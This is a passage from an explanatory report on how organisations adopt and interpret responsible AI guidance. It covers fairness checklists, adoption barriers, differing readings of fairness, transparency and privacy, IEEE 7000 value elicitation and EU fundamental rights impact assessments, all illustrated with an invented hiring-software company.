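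The study identified what practitioners want from a checklist but did not measure whether using one makes products fairer. *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, a later paper by Madaio, Chen and colleagues, examined how practitioners adapt a general fairness checklist to their own work. Data scientists and product managers rewrote items and built them into the tools they already used. A company should allow time for this, since a general checklist can be too vague for a particular product.

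### How far teams have adopted guidance

Khan, Akbar and colleagues (2022), in *AI Ethics*, surveyed 99 AI practitioners and legal professionals from 20 countries in 2021 and 2022. Of these, 77% said their organisation considered ethics in its AI work or developed policies for AI projects. This question was easier to say yes to than the one that drew six unanimous noes in 2019, because having a policy was enough. Of the respondents, 82% named a lack of ethical knowledge as a challenge.

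Deng and colleagues found clearer signs of change in studies published since 2023. More companies have staff with formal responsibility for responsible AI, and some developers now test for fairness out of habit, whereas many participants in earlier studies had never done it. Some teams now use open-source testing tools in their daily work, though few practitioners knew of these tools before 2022. Some employers count good documentation towards performance targets. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023, and they felt that people had come to treat AI ethics as more important.

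We can't tell from this research what share of teams uses such guidance. About two-thirds of the 161 studies relied on interviews, with 27 participants on average, and only nine studies included anyone from Asia. People who volunteer for an interview about responsible AI probably care about it more than their colleagues. The research ends in August 2025, and most of it concerns systems that classify or predict. Teams that work with generative AI find it harder to define a fair output because the system can produce almost anything.

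The most widely reported barrier is still that companies put building and releasing products ahead of responsible AI, which more than 120 papers describe. People working on responsible AI often have to fit into budgets and timetables that product teams set. Many responsible AI teams are badly understaffed, particularly in design, user research and policy, where jobs tend to be insecure. Engineers who could test for fairness are assigned to model development first. The remaining staff take on tasks outside their roles, and some burn out. Deng and colleagues give no figures for redundancies, so it is unclear how much staff cuts have added to the shortage.

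The guidance itself is often a barrier too. More than 100 papers found it too abstract for everyday decisions. A 2024 survey of over 1,000 senior executives found that organisations still struggled to apply large technology companies' published guidelines. Start-ups have the most difficulty because they are trying to survive and rarely have staff to spare.

Incentives have improved somewhat. Managers are more willing to pay for the work when a customer demands it or when they expect a new law. The screening company's developers can therefore cite the EU's hiring rules as a good reason to start well before December 2027.

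### Four ways to introduce guidance

A mandate from senior management is quick, and it gives developers permission to spend time on the work. It also spares them from persuading their managers, which Vakkuri and Kemell consider difficult. But some companies in finance, healthcare and human resources have formally required fairness testing without assigning anyone with the expertise to do it. The screening company's mandate should therefore come with allotted hours and a trained tester.

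A specialist team has knowledge that most developers lack and can carry lessons from one product to the next, but everyone else may then leave the subject to the specialists. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025), whose title uses RAI for responsible AI, describes this happening at a technology organisation where researchers observed about 22 hours of meetings and working sessions in 2023. The specialists wrote templates, provided training and coached developers. Even so, one data scientist skipped a template's sections on fairness and validation, and another replied at once that the project had no responsible AI concerns. The subject came up only once, in passing, at the project meetings the researchers attended. This was only one organisation, but its specialists were already doing much of what experts recommend.

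Nahar and colleagues then tried to interest such developers by using a language model to write stories about severe and surprising harm that a developer's own system might cause. In one story, maintenance software keeps postponing repairs to a building's accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it, until the lift breaks down and traps a disabled employee for hours. The researchers tested the stories on 29 practitioners, most of whom had no special interest in responsible AI. Those who read these stories spent about ten times as long looking for harms as those who read ordinary stories, and found five times as many new categories of harm.

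This fits the Dieselgate finding, and a Value Lead could easily use such stories in a first workshop. But the trial measured immediate engagement, not changes to products. Dramatic stories might also distract a team from ordinary harms, such as a capable applicant never getting an interview.

Nobody needs to remember steps that are built into existing tools. Deng and colleagues found that responsible AI work lasts longer when it is part of routine product reviews, model evaluations and launch decisions. Some organisations add it to the privacy assessments they already require. The screening company could have its software block any release that breaks its 80% rule for shortlisting women. Such a check works well for a problem that someone has already defined, but it does not help the team find new ones. Most fairness toolkits also concentrate on a model's outputs and give little help with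 earlier decisions, such as how to label the data. Nahar and colleagues also warn that reminders can prompt action at first without changing long-term behaviour.

Guidance can also start from what developers want. Choudhuri, Moussaoui and colleagues (2026), in *What Should I Do?*, asked 860 Microsoft developers in 2025 where they wanted AI in their work and where they didn't, and condensed the answers into 35 guidelines. One prohibits AI from making final security-critical decisions, and another requires it to ask for clarification instead of guessing. A year later, 258 other developers at Microsoft, its subsidiary GitHub and the drug company Pfizer rated the guidelines. Excluding "unsure" answers, the developers found a guideline clear in 92% of ratings, found it relevant to their work in 91% and wanted to adopt it in 89%. Support was weakest for limiting AI's role in mentoring, at 61%.

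Few ethics documents could get such approval. However, only about 8% of the Microsoft developers invited to the second survey responded, and developers who want to adopt a guideline may not follow it under a deadline. Unlike ethics standards, the guidelines cover developers' use of AI in their own work, and they protect things developers care about, such as being able to review code in small pieces. None of them addresses whether a finished product is fair to outsiders, which is unsurprising because no outsiders took part. The screening company could borrow the approach by asking its developers where fairness checks fail in practice, but it should have applicants comment on the resulting rules.

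None of these studies compared the four approaches, so there is little reason to rely on just one. The screening company could start with a mandate that sets aside time, and have a Value Lead adapt a checklist with the developers. It can add automated checks once the team knows what to measure.

### Signs that adoption is only on paper

The dates on records are the easiest thing to check. One team that Nahar and colleagues studied filled in its assessment templates afterwards, solely to show clients that it had complied. If the first entry in the screening company's bias profile dates from a week before release, the profile probably did not influence the design.

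Blank sections, unexplained "not applicable" answers and an excess of results are all suspicious. Some developers have run every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked measures to justify the model. A reviewer can ask a developer why the team chose a particular measure. If only the specialist team can answer, the developers have probably not taken part. Where a company relies on automated checks, the reviewer should look at how often people override them and the reasons they give.

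Committees and policies on their own are weak evidence that practices have changed. Deng and colleagues cite research showing that many American employers responded to discrimination law by setting up new personnel procedures. Courts treated these procedures as evidence of diligence even where practices had not changed.

The most useful thing to ask a team for is a decision that the work changed, such as a feature it dropped or a release it delayed. A team that changed nothing may have had good reason, but its notes should show which alternatives it considered and why it rejected them.

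## How teams interpret the words of the guidance

A team with the time and authority to follow a standard still has to decide what the standard's words mean for its product. Terms such as fairness, transparency, accountability and autonomy are so broad that people with very different views can accept them. Those differences often become apparent only when someone has to build something.

### One sentence, three readings

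Suppose the screening company adopts guidance that includes the sentence "The system should treat applicants fairly, whatever their background." A data scientist, a lawyer and a product manager each start working on it.

The data scientist takes "fairly" to mean that the software makes mistakes equally often for men and women. Checking this requires past applications with a record of who turned out to be good at the job. The data scientist calculates what share of capable men and what share of capable women the software would have rejected, and adjusts the model until the two shares are close. "Background" comes to mean only what the records contain, which includes sex and age but not whether someone left work to look after a parent.

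The lawyer reads the sentence as a ban on unlawful discrimination and takes "background" to mean the characteristics the law protects. They go through the software's filters, ask for evidence that each one relates to the job, and keep a file in case an applicant sues. The lawyer would probably look at the rule against career gaps because it rejects more women. They might not consider social class, since many countries' discrimination laws do not cover it.

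The product manager thinks about what it is like to apply. That leads to a box where applicants can explain a career gap, a rejection email that gives reasons, and a button to ask for a person to review the decision. Applicants may much prefer the new version even if nobody has changed the ranking.

All this work is useful, and all three people could honestly report that they had followed the guidance. But the company may not be able to afford all of it before the next release, and whoever runs the project will tend to fund the work that fits how they first understood the guidance.

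Real requirements can be worded just as loosely. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) discusses a requirement that a loan system treat applicants fairly regardless of their financial background. A lender has to look at applicants' finances, so a developer who took the requirement literally could hardly build the product.

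### How fairness becomes a data problem

Boufaied and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners about AI projects in 23 countries. Twelve defined fairness mainly in terms of good, balanced data and the results it produces, ten in terms of how the model behaves, and four as an ethical or operational duty. A few answers fell into more than one category.

Engineers probably favour the data reading because they can act on it at once by cleaning records or collecting more. But this may not fix the problem. Even if the screening company trained its model on equal numbers of men's and women's CVs, the model could favour men because it would learn from the decisions of past managers who favoured them.

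Some participants narrowed the meaning of fairness much further. One said that a model working on Covid-19 data was fair if its accuracy was above 80%. Overall accuracy reveals little about fairness, because a model can be 90% accurate and still be wrong about every member of a minority that makes up 10% of patients. Another participant had translated fairness into a requirement that a model predict traffic levels consistently across all types of road. A team can build and test that, but whether it is fair to people depends on who uses which roads, which the requirement leaves out.

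The way teams write requirements helps explain this. Ten participants said they started from problems they had noticed in the data, while only two said they relied mainly on stakeholders or experts to turn a concern into a requirement. More consulted such people at some point, but technical and domain experts still did most of the interpreting. Ten participants also said their organisations had no official documentation of fairness requirements, so a new colleague would have to ask around to learn what the team had meant by "fairness".

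The recruitment messages for this study did not mention fairness, so its participants were probably less committed to the subject than most people who volunteer for interviews about it. But the interviewers explained the term to anyone who did not know it before continuing, which may have made some participants sound better informed than they were at work.

In the doctoral dissertation *Beyond the Algorithm*, Malone-Gawu (2025) examined how AI professionals in North America experience bias. Malone-Gawu interviewed data scientists, consultants, founders and others for 45 to 75 minutes each, and compared the interviews with published documents and case studies. The dissertation reports nine participants, though its participant list has ten entries and one passage mentions eleven. Participants traced bias to historical data, company priorities and their own habits of thought.

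They also said that companies, and even single teams, choose their own definitions of fairness. One developer said fairness "depends on what your company values", and wanted global standards instead. A project manager thought most users assume a system is fair because they confuse precision with justice, much as the participant with the 80% threshold did. The interviews are reasonable evidence of how these professionals think about bias, but weaker evidence of what causes it.

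### Transparency for whom

Teams interpret "transparency" differently depending on the audience they have in mind. *Transparency Regulation Toolkit for Responsible AI* (Krook, Winter and colleagues, 2024) draws on workshops in Bristol and Antwerp about how smaller firms interpret transparency rules. A project manager wanted to know what happens to the medical symptoms people tell an AI system. A data scientist saw a chance to "tick-off" some of the rules by disclosing the training data. That disclosure would not much help the people two Antwerp participants described: a doctor who needs to know how the software reached its result, and a refused loan applicant who wants a simple reason.

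Krook and colleagues therefore advise firms to settle the audience and purpose before choosing a technique. This is sensible, but a team that chooses its audience carefully can still end up with a narrow meaning. In *The Narrowing of Values*, the social scientist David Moats describes long-term fieldwork at a Finnish AI ethics start-up that was creating public registers of the AI systems used by the cities of Helsinki and Amsterdam. The start-up began with a set of principles and settled on transparency as the one that would make the others possible. It then consulted AI developers, city governments and members of the public about what a register should disclose, and designed different levels of detail for casual readers, journalists and developers.

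By the end, transparency had come to mean information that organisations reported about themselves. According to scholars whom Moats cites, an older meaning was that companies opened their records and accounts to outside watchdogs. Moats does not think anyone narrowed the word in bad faith. The start-up had limited power to compel companies, and it needed the cooperation of people with their own ideas about what transparency should involve. Consultation therefore does not reliably prevent narrowing and can even contribute to it.

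The same term can also mean different things within one large organisation. For *Navigating the responsible AI landscape*, Cools (2025) interviewed 22 people at the BBC in late 2023 and held a workshop with six. The BBC already had written AI principles, but its departments interpreted transparency and explainability differently, and it was unclear which department was responsible for what. The research did not cover generative AI, which BBC staff were not allowed to use in their work at the time.

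### Accountability, autonomy and privacy

People's readings of ethical terms do not follow their job titles as neatly as in the invented example. For *From Values to Frameworks*, Roberts and Zarrin (2025) held half-hour interviews with 11 people who develop, market or sell AI agents, which are systems that pursue goals with little supervision. Participants worked through three scenarios that got harder in stages, and explained what they would do and why. In one, an agent assigns tasks to field workers, and employers start using its recommendations to decide on bonuses and promotions. The agent then turns out to favour people who will work irregular hours, and therefore men, younger workers and people without children.

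The researchers expected participants to weigh 12 values from an earlier survey, including fairness and accountability, but most participants rarely mentioned them. They reasoned mainly about customers and the law, about technical safeguards, or about moral duties beyond either. Most people largely stuck to one of these approaches. Technical staff leaned towards safeguards, while product and project managers were divided between customers and morality.

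These approaches lead to different ideas of accountability. One software engineer held the tool's user responsible, and asked, "If I use OneNote to map a robbery is it OneNote's fault?" Another wanted a human to make the final decision. A product manager argued that something can be wrong without being illegal. The first view might lead the screening company to add a contract clause making employers responsible, and the second might lead it to add a review screen for recruiters. The product manager's view could lead the company to drop the career-gap filter even if customers wanted it.

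Teams can reinterpret whose autonomy matters in the same way. Roberts and Zarrin reproduce a definition in which a system that respects autonomy gives people choices and preserves their control over their lives. Participants who reasoned about customers emphasised the autonomy of the business buying the agent. Letting a recruiter set any filter gives the recruiter more freedom at the expense of the applicants it rejects.

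The study is small, and sorting people by their reasoning depends on interpretation. For example, Roberts and Zarrin quote an engineering manager to illustrate reasoning about safeguards, but elsewhere describe the same person as consistently focused on customers. Their finding that people often ignore the official vocabulary is more reliable than their three categories.

People who share a moral purpose can also read the same word in opposite ways. For *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people between October 2025 and February 2026 who worked on AI systems to combat human trafficking. They came from law enforcement, business, research and organisations that support survivors. All of them wanted to reduce exploitation, so their disagreement is hard to attribute to indifference.

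Participants differed most clearly on privacy. One participant's organisation had built a chatbot for people who might be victims. Its designers saw traceable data as a danger to victims and assumed that an abuser could be looking over the user's shoulder, so the chatbot has no accounts, does not collect IP addresses, resets after two hours of inactivity and has a button for leaving quickly. An investigator who worked with dark-web data cared about the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, as far as it meant protecting the data already in hand. Beyond that, the investigator was willing to exploit any data that might expose trafficking and help find victims.

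Participants' work settings did not determine how they interpreted privacy either. Another participant, who built tools for police and border agencies, thought that identifying individuals made a system far riskier and that human rights justified the resulting limits on investigations. Do-Ngoc and Carmel suggest that this person's academic background may have made other interpretations easier to see. The researchers relied on what people told them and did not observe anyone at work. They also interviewed no survivors, so the study cannot show which interpretation of privacy survivors would have preferred.

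### Tighter definitions or better judgement

Many researchers describe such problems as a gap between principles and practice. In *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI*, Schiff, Rakova and colleagues (2020) offered five explanations for the gap, including divisions between disciplines and an excess of tools. They recommended a broad and flexible impact assessment to close it. In this view, the principle comes first and the team's task is to carry it out.

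Defining the words more tightly can make that task easier. Boufaied and colleagues call for teams to agree with stakeholders on well-defined meanings of fairness, ways to measure it and formal processes. One of Malone-Gawu's participants wanted companies to audit models as routinely as they test for security. Teams that share a definition can compare their work. An auditor can also find that one of them has failed, which would be impossible if each team chose its own meaning of "fair" after seeing the results.

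Other researchers reject the idea of a gap between principles and practice. Ruster and Davis (2025), in *The Gaps that Never Were*, did fieldwork with three start-ups and found that principles and practices were intertwined and changed over time. Do-Ngoc and Carmel likewise argue that teams work out what a principle means as they choose data and decide what a system may infer from it. Those choices are ethical, so a team cannot settle the ethics first and leave the rest to engineers. They think a checklist alone may be too rigid. Others worry that a team with a tight definition will meet it and stop thinking. The screening company could pass its 80% rule for shortlisting women and never check how the software treats disabled applicants.

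The interviews give each side some support. A clear definition would have corrected the participant who equated fairness with 80% accuracy, and a shared one might have helped the BBC's departments. But the investigator already had a precise standard for privacy in the GDPR, and seems to have considered privacy no further after complying with it. A definition also would not have settled a choice faced by another team in the trafficking study, which was building a tool to screen workers for exploitation. Frontline staff wanted photographs to tell apart workers with similar names. The developers weighed this against the risks to workers of storing the pictures, and decided not to store them.

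Judgement also fails, especially when nobody thinks to ask a question. When the interviewers asked a participant who analysed visa and travel records whether the work might lead to racial profiling, the participant had nothing to add. If a question about profiling had been compulsory, the project would at least have had to answer it. Judgement can also favour the person making it, as when a technology developer in the same study held that ethics was a matter for whoever applied the technology.

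None of these studies compared teams with and without tight definitions, so they cannot show which approach leads to better products. The two sides also differ less than they seem to. Boufaied and colleagues want definitions that suit the context, and Do-Ngoc and Carmel want teams to document their assumptions, concerns, trade-offs and rejected alternatives. One of Malone-Gawu's participants described ethics as "a mindset, not a module", even though the participants broadly favoured regulation and audits.

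A reasonable compromise is for each project to define terms such as fairness before it tests anything, and to change a definition only with a recorded reason. An auditor can then check the work against the definition and question the definition itself. However, two hiring tools could conform to the same standard with different definitions of fairness, and a buyer could not tell from the certificates. For products as similar and consequential as hiring tools, a common minimum is probably worthwhile even if it leads to some box-ticking.

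### Recording an interpretation

A team can record its reading of a term on one page, but needs to do so only for terms that would lead two members to build different things. Before they meet, each member should write down what the term means and what work it requires, so that the others don't simply adopt the most senior person's view. The group then applies each reading to the same difficult case, such as a capable applicant who spent two years caring for a parent. Someone with the power to change the product decides which reading to use.

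The table shows an invented record for the screening company.

| Entry | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| Term | "Fairly", in "The system should treat applicants fairly, whatever their background" |
| Reading chosen | Capable applicants have a similar chance of reaching the shortlist whatever their sex, age, ethnicity, disability or caring history, and anyone rejected can ask a person to look again |
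| Readings rejected | "Accurate overall", because it can hide errors about small groups; "lawful", because it is a minimum and may leave out carers; "applicants are satisfied", because they cannot see how the software ranked others |
| Who decided | The head of product, on 3 March, after hearing from the data scientist, the lawyer and two rejected applicants; the lawyer thought the promise about caring history too broad |
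| What would reopen the question | A complaint about a group the team had not considered; a customer using the software for promotions; a change in the law; human reviewers often reversing the software's rejections |

The rejected readings matter most after the original team has left. The worker-screening tool later moved to a partner organisation and expanded to other countries. A new developer who found no photographs in it could easily take this for an oversight and add them. A note explaining why the original team left them out would prevent that and let the new team reconsider if circumstances had changed.

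Naming the person who made the decision deals with the confusion over responsibility that Cools found at the BBC, and makes it harder for a company to present a manager's choice as a technical necessity. The record should include any disagreement, because whoever objected may have seen a problem that later turns up in complaints.

The conditions for reopening the question should be observable events, and a named person should watch for them. "Review regularly" is too vague. Moats regards some narrowing as inevitable and suggests asking how reversible it is and how readily complaints from outsiders can change it. The screening company should therefore publish its chosen reading in plain language and give applicants an address where they can challenge it.

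## Finding out which human values a system affects

A team can define "fairness" carefully and still overlook a value nobody thought to discuss. IEEE 7000 makes this less likely through its first two processes, "Concept of Operations and Context Exploration" and "Ethical Values Elicitation and Prioritization."

### Describing the system in use

A concept of operations describes how a system will work from the point of view of the people who deal with it. It covers what the system is for, who operates it and where, and what happens before and after. The team drafts it first so that stakeholders have something definite to react to.

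An account of the screening software might begin with an employer advertising a job and setting filters. Applicants upload their CVs, and the software scores and sorts them. A recruiter reads the top 20 and rejects everyone else without opening their files, and the software sends the emails. Because those files go unopened, the software in effect decides what happens to most applicants, even if the company sells it as advice. A list of features would probably leave out the unopened files, and the team can find out about them only by watching recruiters work or asking them.

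The team also has to consider both the culture in which people will use the system and the services it relies on from other companies. Spiekermann and Winkler warn that a partner company can undermine a value the team has tried to protect. If another firm runs the video interviews, for example, the team needs to know how long that firm keeps the recordings.

### Identifying stakeholders

Recruiters and applicants are direct stakeholders of the screening software because they use it. Its indirect stakeholders include applicants' families, the referees named in their CVs, and the colleagues of whoever gets the job. A simple way to find these people is to go through the concept of operations step by step, asking who acts, whose data the software handles, and who loses out if it makes a mistake.

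Spiekermann and Winkler want a broad group of critical stakeholder representatives to work on the values alongside the project team. They cite the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that a fair discussion is open to everyone it concerns, lets them challenge any claim and puts no pressure on them. A company workshop will usually not meet these conditions. An applicant may not want to challenge an employer they hope to work for, and a recruiter may not want to criticise the software in front of the manager who bought it. Separate sessions for each group would help with both problems.

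### Three ethical questions, and sometimes a fourth

The team then asks three questions, each from a major theory in Western ethics. Utilitarianism judges actions by their consequences for everyone's well-being. Virtue ethics is about what makes a good character. Duty ethics, or deontology, holds that some principles bind us whatever the consequences. Immanuel Kant tested such principles by asking whether you could want everyone to follow them.

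The table paraphrases the questions that Bednar and Spiekermann asked students, as reported in *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022). The answers for the screening software are invented.

| Theory | Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | What consequences could widespread use have for direct and indirect stakeholders? | Recruiters save time, but if most large employers buy the software, a person it misjudges may not get an interview anywhere |
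| Virtue ethics | Which virtues or vices could widespread use encourage in these people? | Recruiters lose the patience to read an unusual CV, and applicants learn to exaggerate |
| Duty ethics | Which of your own principles, ones you would want as universal laws, does the system support or harm? | Nobody should lose a chance of work for reasons they cannot find out |

All three questions are about widespread use because some harms appear only at that scale. For example, an odd hiring filter could keep someone out of work if every employer used it, but is only a nuisance at one employer.

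Philosophers have objected that utilitarian reasoning can justify harming a few people to benefit many, that duties can conflict, and that virtue ethics gives few clear rules for action. These objections matter less here than in a final decision, because the team is using the theories to collect ideas and does not have to agree on which is right. A more practical risk is that people answering the duty question will mistake company norms such as growth or innovation for moral principles.

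If the local culture has its own ethical tradition, the team can add a fourth question from it. In a country with a strong Confucian tradition, it might ask how the software affects people's duties to their parents. That question could lead the team to consider the applicant whose career gap came from looking after a sick father. An article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2021) explains that the draft standard required the three Western perspectives but only recommended others, so even a team in Seoul could have left out Confucian ethics.

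### Core values, qualities and dispositions

These questions can produce more material than a team can easily use. Spiekermann and Winkler report that students found 54 distinct ways a telemedicine platform might violate a value and 63 values it might promote. IEEE 7000 gives teams three layers for sorting this material, which Spiekermann and Winkler illustrate with an app that tracks older customers' location inside a fashion shop.

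A core value is central to the system in its setting, and people usually want it for its own sake. In the shop, it was helpfulness. A value quality is a concrete way in which the core value is fulfilled or undermined. For helpfulness, the qualities included quick access to sales staff, finding one's way around and saving time. A value disposition is a feature of the system that enables or inhibits a value, such as a big green button in the app that calls a member of staff to the customer.

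Keeping the layers separate helps a team see alternatives. A team that treats the button as the goal will take location tracking for granted, but if the goal is quick access to staff, a call button on the fitting-room wall might work as well without tracking anyone. The layers also show when one feature affects two values. For example, the location data that brings help to a customer also reveals where that customer has been.

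At the screening company, fairness might be a core value, and giving credit for skills gained outside paid work might be one of its qualities. The filter that rejects people with career gaps is a disposition that inhibits fairness.

### Filling in what stakeholders leave out

Stakeholders can usually tell when something threatens a value, but few can describe the value fully. Someone asked about a voice assistant might say that the company should not sell recordings, record without permission or store data insecurely. Each of these is a quality of privacy. Anyone who knows the EU's data protection law could add others, such as collecting no more data than necessary and letting people correct mistakes.

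The team therefore carries out a conceptual analysis, a term from value sensitive design. For each core value, it compares the qualities that stakeholders named with those in the law and the philosophical literature, and adds what is missing. Spiekermann and Winkler often keep the wording of these more established sources, which makes the result easier for a lawyer to check. For example, an applicant might ask the screening company to delete old CVs but not know about the legal limits on fully automated decisions. The team would add those limits during the analysis.

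This works well for a value that someone has mentioned, but it is less likely to help with one that never came up, because the team has no entry to complete for it.

### What 71 students found

In *The Power of Ethics*, Bednar and Spiekermann (2023) tested whether the three questions bring up values that ordinary planning misses. They compared the questions with product roadmapping, in which a company plans future features by looking at new technology, competitors and presumed customer needs. The participants were 71 master's students in information systems. Twelve worked on an app that organises bike couriers' jobs and pay, and 24 on a smart teddy bear for children aged two to nine. The other 35 worked in 18 teams on a real start-up's telemedicine system, which connects patients with a general practitioner online and then refers them to specialists. Each team's answers counted as one set,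 so the averages come from 54 sets of answers.

The students had about six hours of lectures on innovation planning, including roadmapping, and then drew up a roadmap. Some weeks later, after six hours on the ethical theories, they answered the utilitarian, virtue and duty questions in that order. They named the value behind each answer and suggested how the product could take account of it. Coders sorted more than 2,000 ideas and counted each one only the first time a student or team had it, so if privacy was already in someone's roadmap, it did not count under the ethical questions.

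| Average per student or team | Roadmap | Added by the three questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas relating to a value | 5.4 | 17.8 |
| Possible adverse effects | 0 | 10.0 |
| Stakeholder groups mentioned | 2.3 | 4.9 |

About 62% of the value ideas in the roadmaps were technical, such as ease of use and security, compared with 5% of those from the ethical questions. About half of the ideas from the questions concerned individuals, for example their free time or control over their work. Social values such as community and human contact made up 11% of the ideas from the questions, compared with 2% of those in the roadmaps.

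The utilitarian question produced an average of 9.3 value ideas, the virtue question 5.9 and the duty question 2.5. The duty question was asked last, when students had already used up many ideas, but it had also produced the fewest in two small pilot studies, in one of which it was asked second.

The companion paper, *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy*, gives reasons to ask the virtue and duty questions as well as the utilitarian one. Students answering the utilitarian question tended to raise familiar concerns such as health, privacy and profit. The virtue question drew out 44 of the 47 virtues they named, including the courage that a child might lose by always having a digital companion. Answers to the duty question had the highest share of values that people want for their own sake, such as freedom and equality, although many students also repeated their earlier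 points about privacy.

### How far to trust the result

The most striking difference was in adverse effects, with none from the roadmapping task and ten from the ethical task. This depends heavily on the instructions, because students were asked to identify harms only in the ethical task. Asking them "What could go wrong?" might have revealed many of the same problems without any philosophy, but no group tried it. Even so, companies that plan only with roadmaps should worry that 54 roadmaps mentioned no harms, including those for a smart toy aimed at small children.

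The instructions affected the count of value ideas as well. Students had to attach a value to every answer in the ethical task, but not to their roadmap entries. Coders often had to infer values from the roadmaps, where more than half of the entries were neutral features such as a search engine. The students also took the tasks in a fixed order. By the time they reached the ethical questions, they knew the product better, had received six more hours of teaching and were about to go over the product three more times. Bednar and Spiekermann acknowledge the problem and advise caution with their statistical tests.

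The researchers' main remedy was to leave out repeated ideas. This makes the count of 17.8 conservative in one respect, because they credited any idea that came up in both tasks to the roadmap. But it probably exaggerates how original the ideas from the ethical questions were. The researchers rated these ideas as twice as original, meaning that fewer participants shared them. Common ideas such as security had often appeared in the roadmaps already, so removing repeats would have made the remaining ideas look rarer.

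A large set of ideas is not necessarily a good one, since ten minor worries about a teddy bear may matter less than one serious worry. Bednar and Spiekermann did not have anyone judge whether the ideas were important, plausible or useful. They argue that every value idea is potentially relevant to later design, and that there were too many for experts to rate, but experts could have rated a sample.

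The participants had studied both computing and business, but they were students earning course credit who would later be examined on both methods. Experienced product managers know more about their customers and might have written better roadmaps. More importantly for IEEE 7000, the students imagined what couriers, children and patients would value, so the study tested the questions without the stakeholders who are supposed to help answer them. Talking to real couriers could have produced fewer but better ideas.

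Spiekermann also helped create the method, so a replication by people with no stake in it would carry more weight. Some of the published results are unflattering, though. Only 1.1% of the value ideas from the ethical questions concerned the environment, and none of those from the roadmaps did. Bednar and Spiekermann point out that students could have considered the electronic waste from smart toys or the emissions from the AI features they proposed. They do not know whether the cause was the instructions or the theories, which have traditionally focused on human beings. A team can fill this gap by adding a question about the environment.

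The study is good evidence that planners overlook harms unless someone asks about them, but much weaker evidence that these three theories are the best way to ask.

### Whether to start from a list

Using a published list of values would be much quicker than holding workshops and asking philosophical questions. A 2019 review of 84 AI ethics documents found 11 shared themes, including transparency, fairness, privacy, dignity and solidarity, and a team could go through all 11 in an afternoon.

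In *From Value-lists to Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, Spiekermann (2021) argues against starting from a list of values, partly because voice assistants differ so much between cultures. In 2017, when a user said "I am so sad," Amazon's Alexa in the United States replied that it wished it had arms to give a cuddle. Yandex's Russian assistant replied, "No one said life is a fun event." The designers were choosing between compassion and toughness, neither of which is among the 11 themes. Spiekermann also argues that a list primes people to look only for what is on it.

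The evidence for priming comes from an exercise in which students in Vienna analysed the shop's location-tracking system. One group read a list of values that included privacy, and concluded that privacy was the most important ethical challenge. Another group, which had no list, visited the shop and talked to older customers. This group concluded that help was the most important value, and that customers cared less about privacy once they got help in return for their location data.

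The exercise is a good argument for visiting the shop, but it cannot show that the list caused the difference between the groups, because one group read the list and the other made the visit. Talking to customers would probably have drawn the visiting students' attention to help even if they had read the list first. A third group that did both would have made the comparison more informative.

Participants can be primed even without a list of values. In the study of three products, more than half the participants raised privacy in response to the duty question for each product. *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* suggests that such answers may partly reflect what people hear in the press. Most developers come to a workshop with an informal list of values already in mind.

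The main argument for lists is that they protect people whom a workshop may not hear from. A few shoppers may think help is a fair exchange for their location data, but a customer hiding from a violent relative could see it very differently, and a team is unlikely to meet that customer on one visit. Mantelero (2026), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, says that a system should fit the ethical values of the groups among whom it operates and, as a separate requirement, respect individuals' rights. People keep those rights even if nobody in the workshop mentions them.

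The students' results show how a list can help. Together, they covered all 11 themes for every product, except that nobody working on the telemedicine system mentioned environmental sustainability and nobody working on the teddy bear mentioned transparency. Parents would surely want to know what a smart toy records about their child, and a list would have reminded the students to consider this. The students may also have covered more themes than a typical company team would, since there were between 12 and 35 of them for each product and the comparison was generous, with "durability" counting towards sustainability.

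Spiekermann does not want to abolish lists, and thinks rigorous use of the five most common principles would be a major step forward. IEEE 7000 has an annex of typical ethical values, and the organisation returns to existing guidelines and laws when it ranks the values it has found. The disagreement is therefore mostly about when to use a list. A sensible order is to question stakeholders first, without showing them a list, and then compare their answers with one. This keeps the list from influencing their answers, and the team may still catch values that everyone forgot.

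### Starting from rights

In an impact assessment, the assessor starts with known rights or types of harm and asks how the system could affect each of them.

ISO/IEC 42005:2025 gives organisations guidance on assessing how an AI system and its foreseeable uses could affect individuals and society. It covers when to do an assessment, how to document it and how to connect it with risk management and an ISO/IEC 42001 management system. It is broader than a rights assessment because it covers benefits as well as harms. Because it contains guidance rather than requirements, a company cannot be certified for following it.

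Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires certain deployers of high-risk systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. Deployers are the organisations that use a system, not the companies that make it. Those covered include public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price certain insurance. A city council that shortlists applicants with the screening software would have to do an assessment, but an ordinary private employer would not.

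The deployer describes how and for how long it will use the system, who it could harm and in what way, how people will oversee it, and what happens if something goes wrong. The last part includes arrangements for complaints, according to the legal text in Mishcon's *Article 27*. The deployer must complete the assessment before first using the system, send the results to the market surveillance authority, and update the information when it changes. In similar cases, it can rely on an assessment the system's maker has already done. The council may therefore ask the screening company for its records, which gives the company a commercial reason to keep good ones.

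On 16 November 2026, the European Commission published a draft template for these assessments, which its AI Office had prepared with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. The Commission's notice *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invites comments until 15 January 2027 and explains that deployers will have to use the final version. The duty to carry out the assessments starts in December 2027, along with the other rules for hiring tools. A council can practise with the draft now, but the questions may change in the final version.

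Mantelero's note, which a European Commission department published in May 2026, sets out a more detailed method. It advises EU-funded researchers and is not official EU guidance. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes the method's four-level scale for the likelihood and severity of harm to each right. The method uses no numerical scores and does not average across rights, so an assessor cannot offset serious discrimination against disabled applicants with better privacy for everyone.

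The rights route can also uncover effects that the ethical questions miss. For AI companion robots in education, Mantelero lists possible effects on freedom of thought, conscience and religion, and on cultural and linguistic diversity. The students with the teddy bear most often mentioned learning, privacy, health and kindness. None of the values named by at least a fifth of them dealt directly with religion or language, although a talking toy could easily influence a child's ideas about both.

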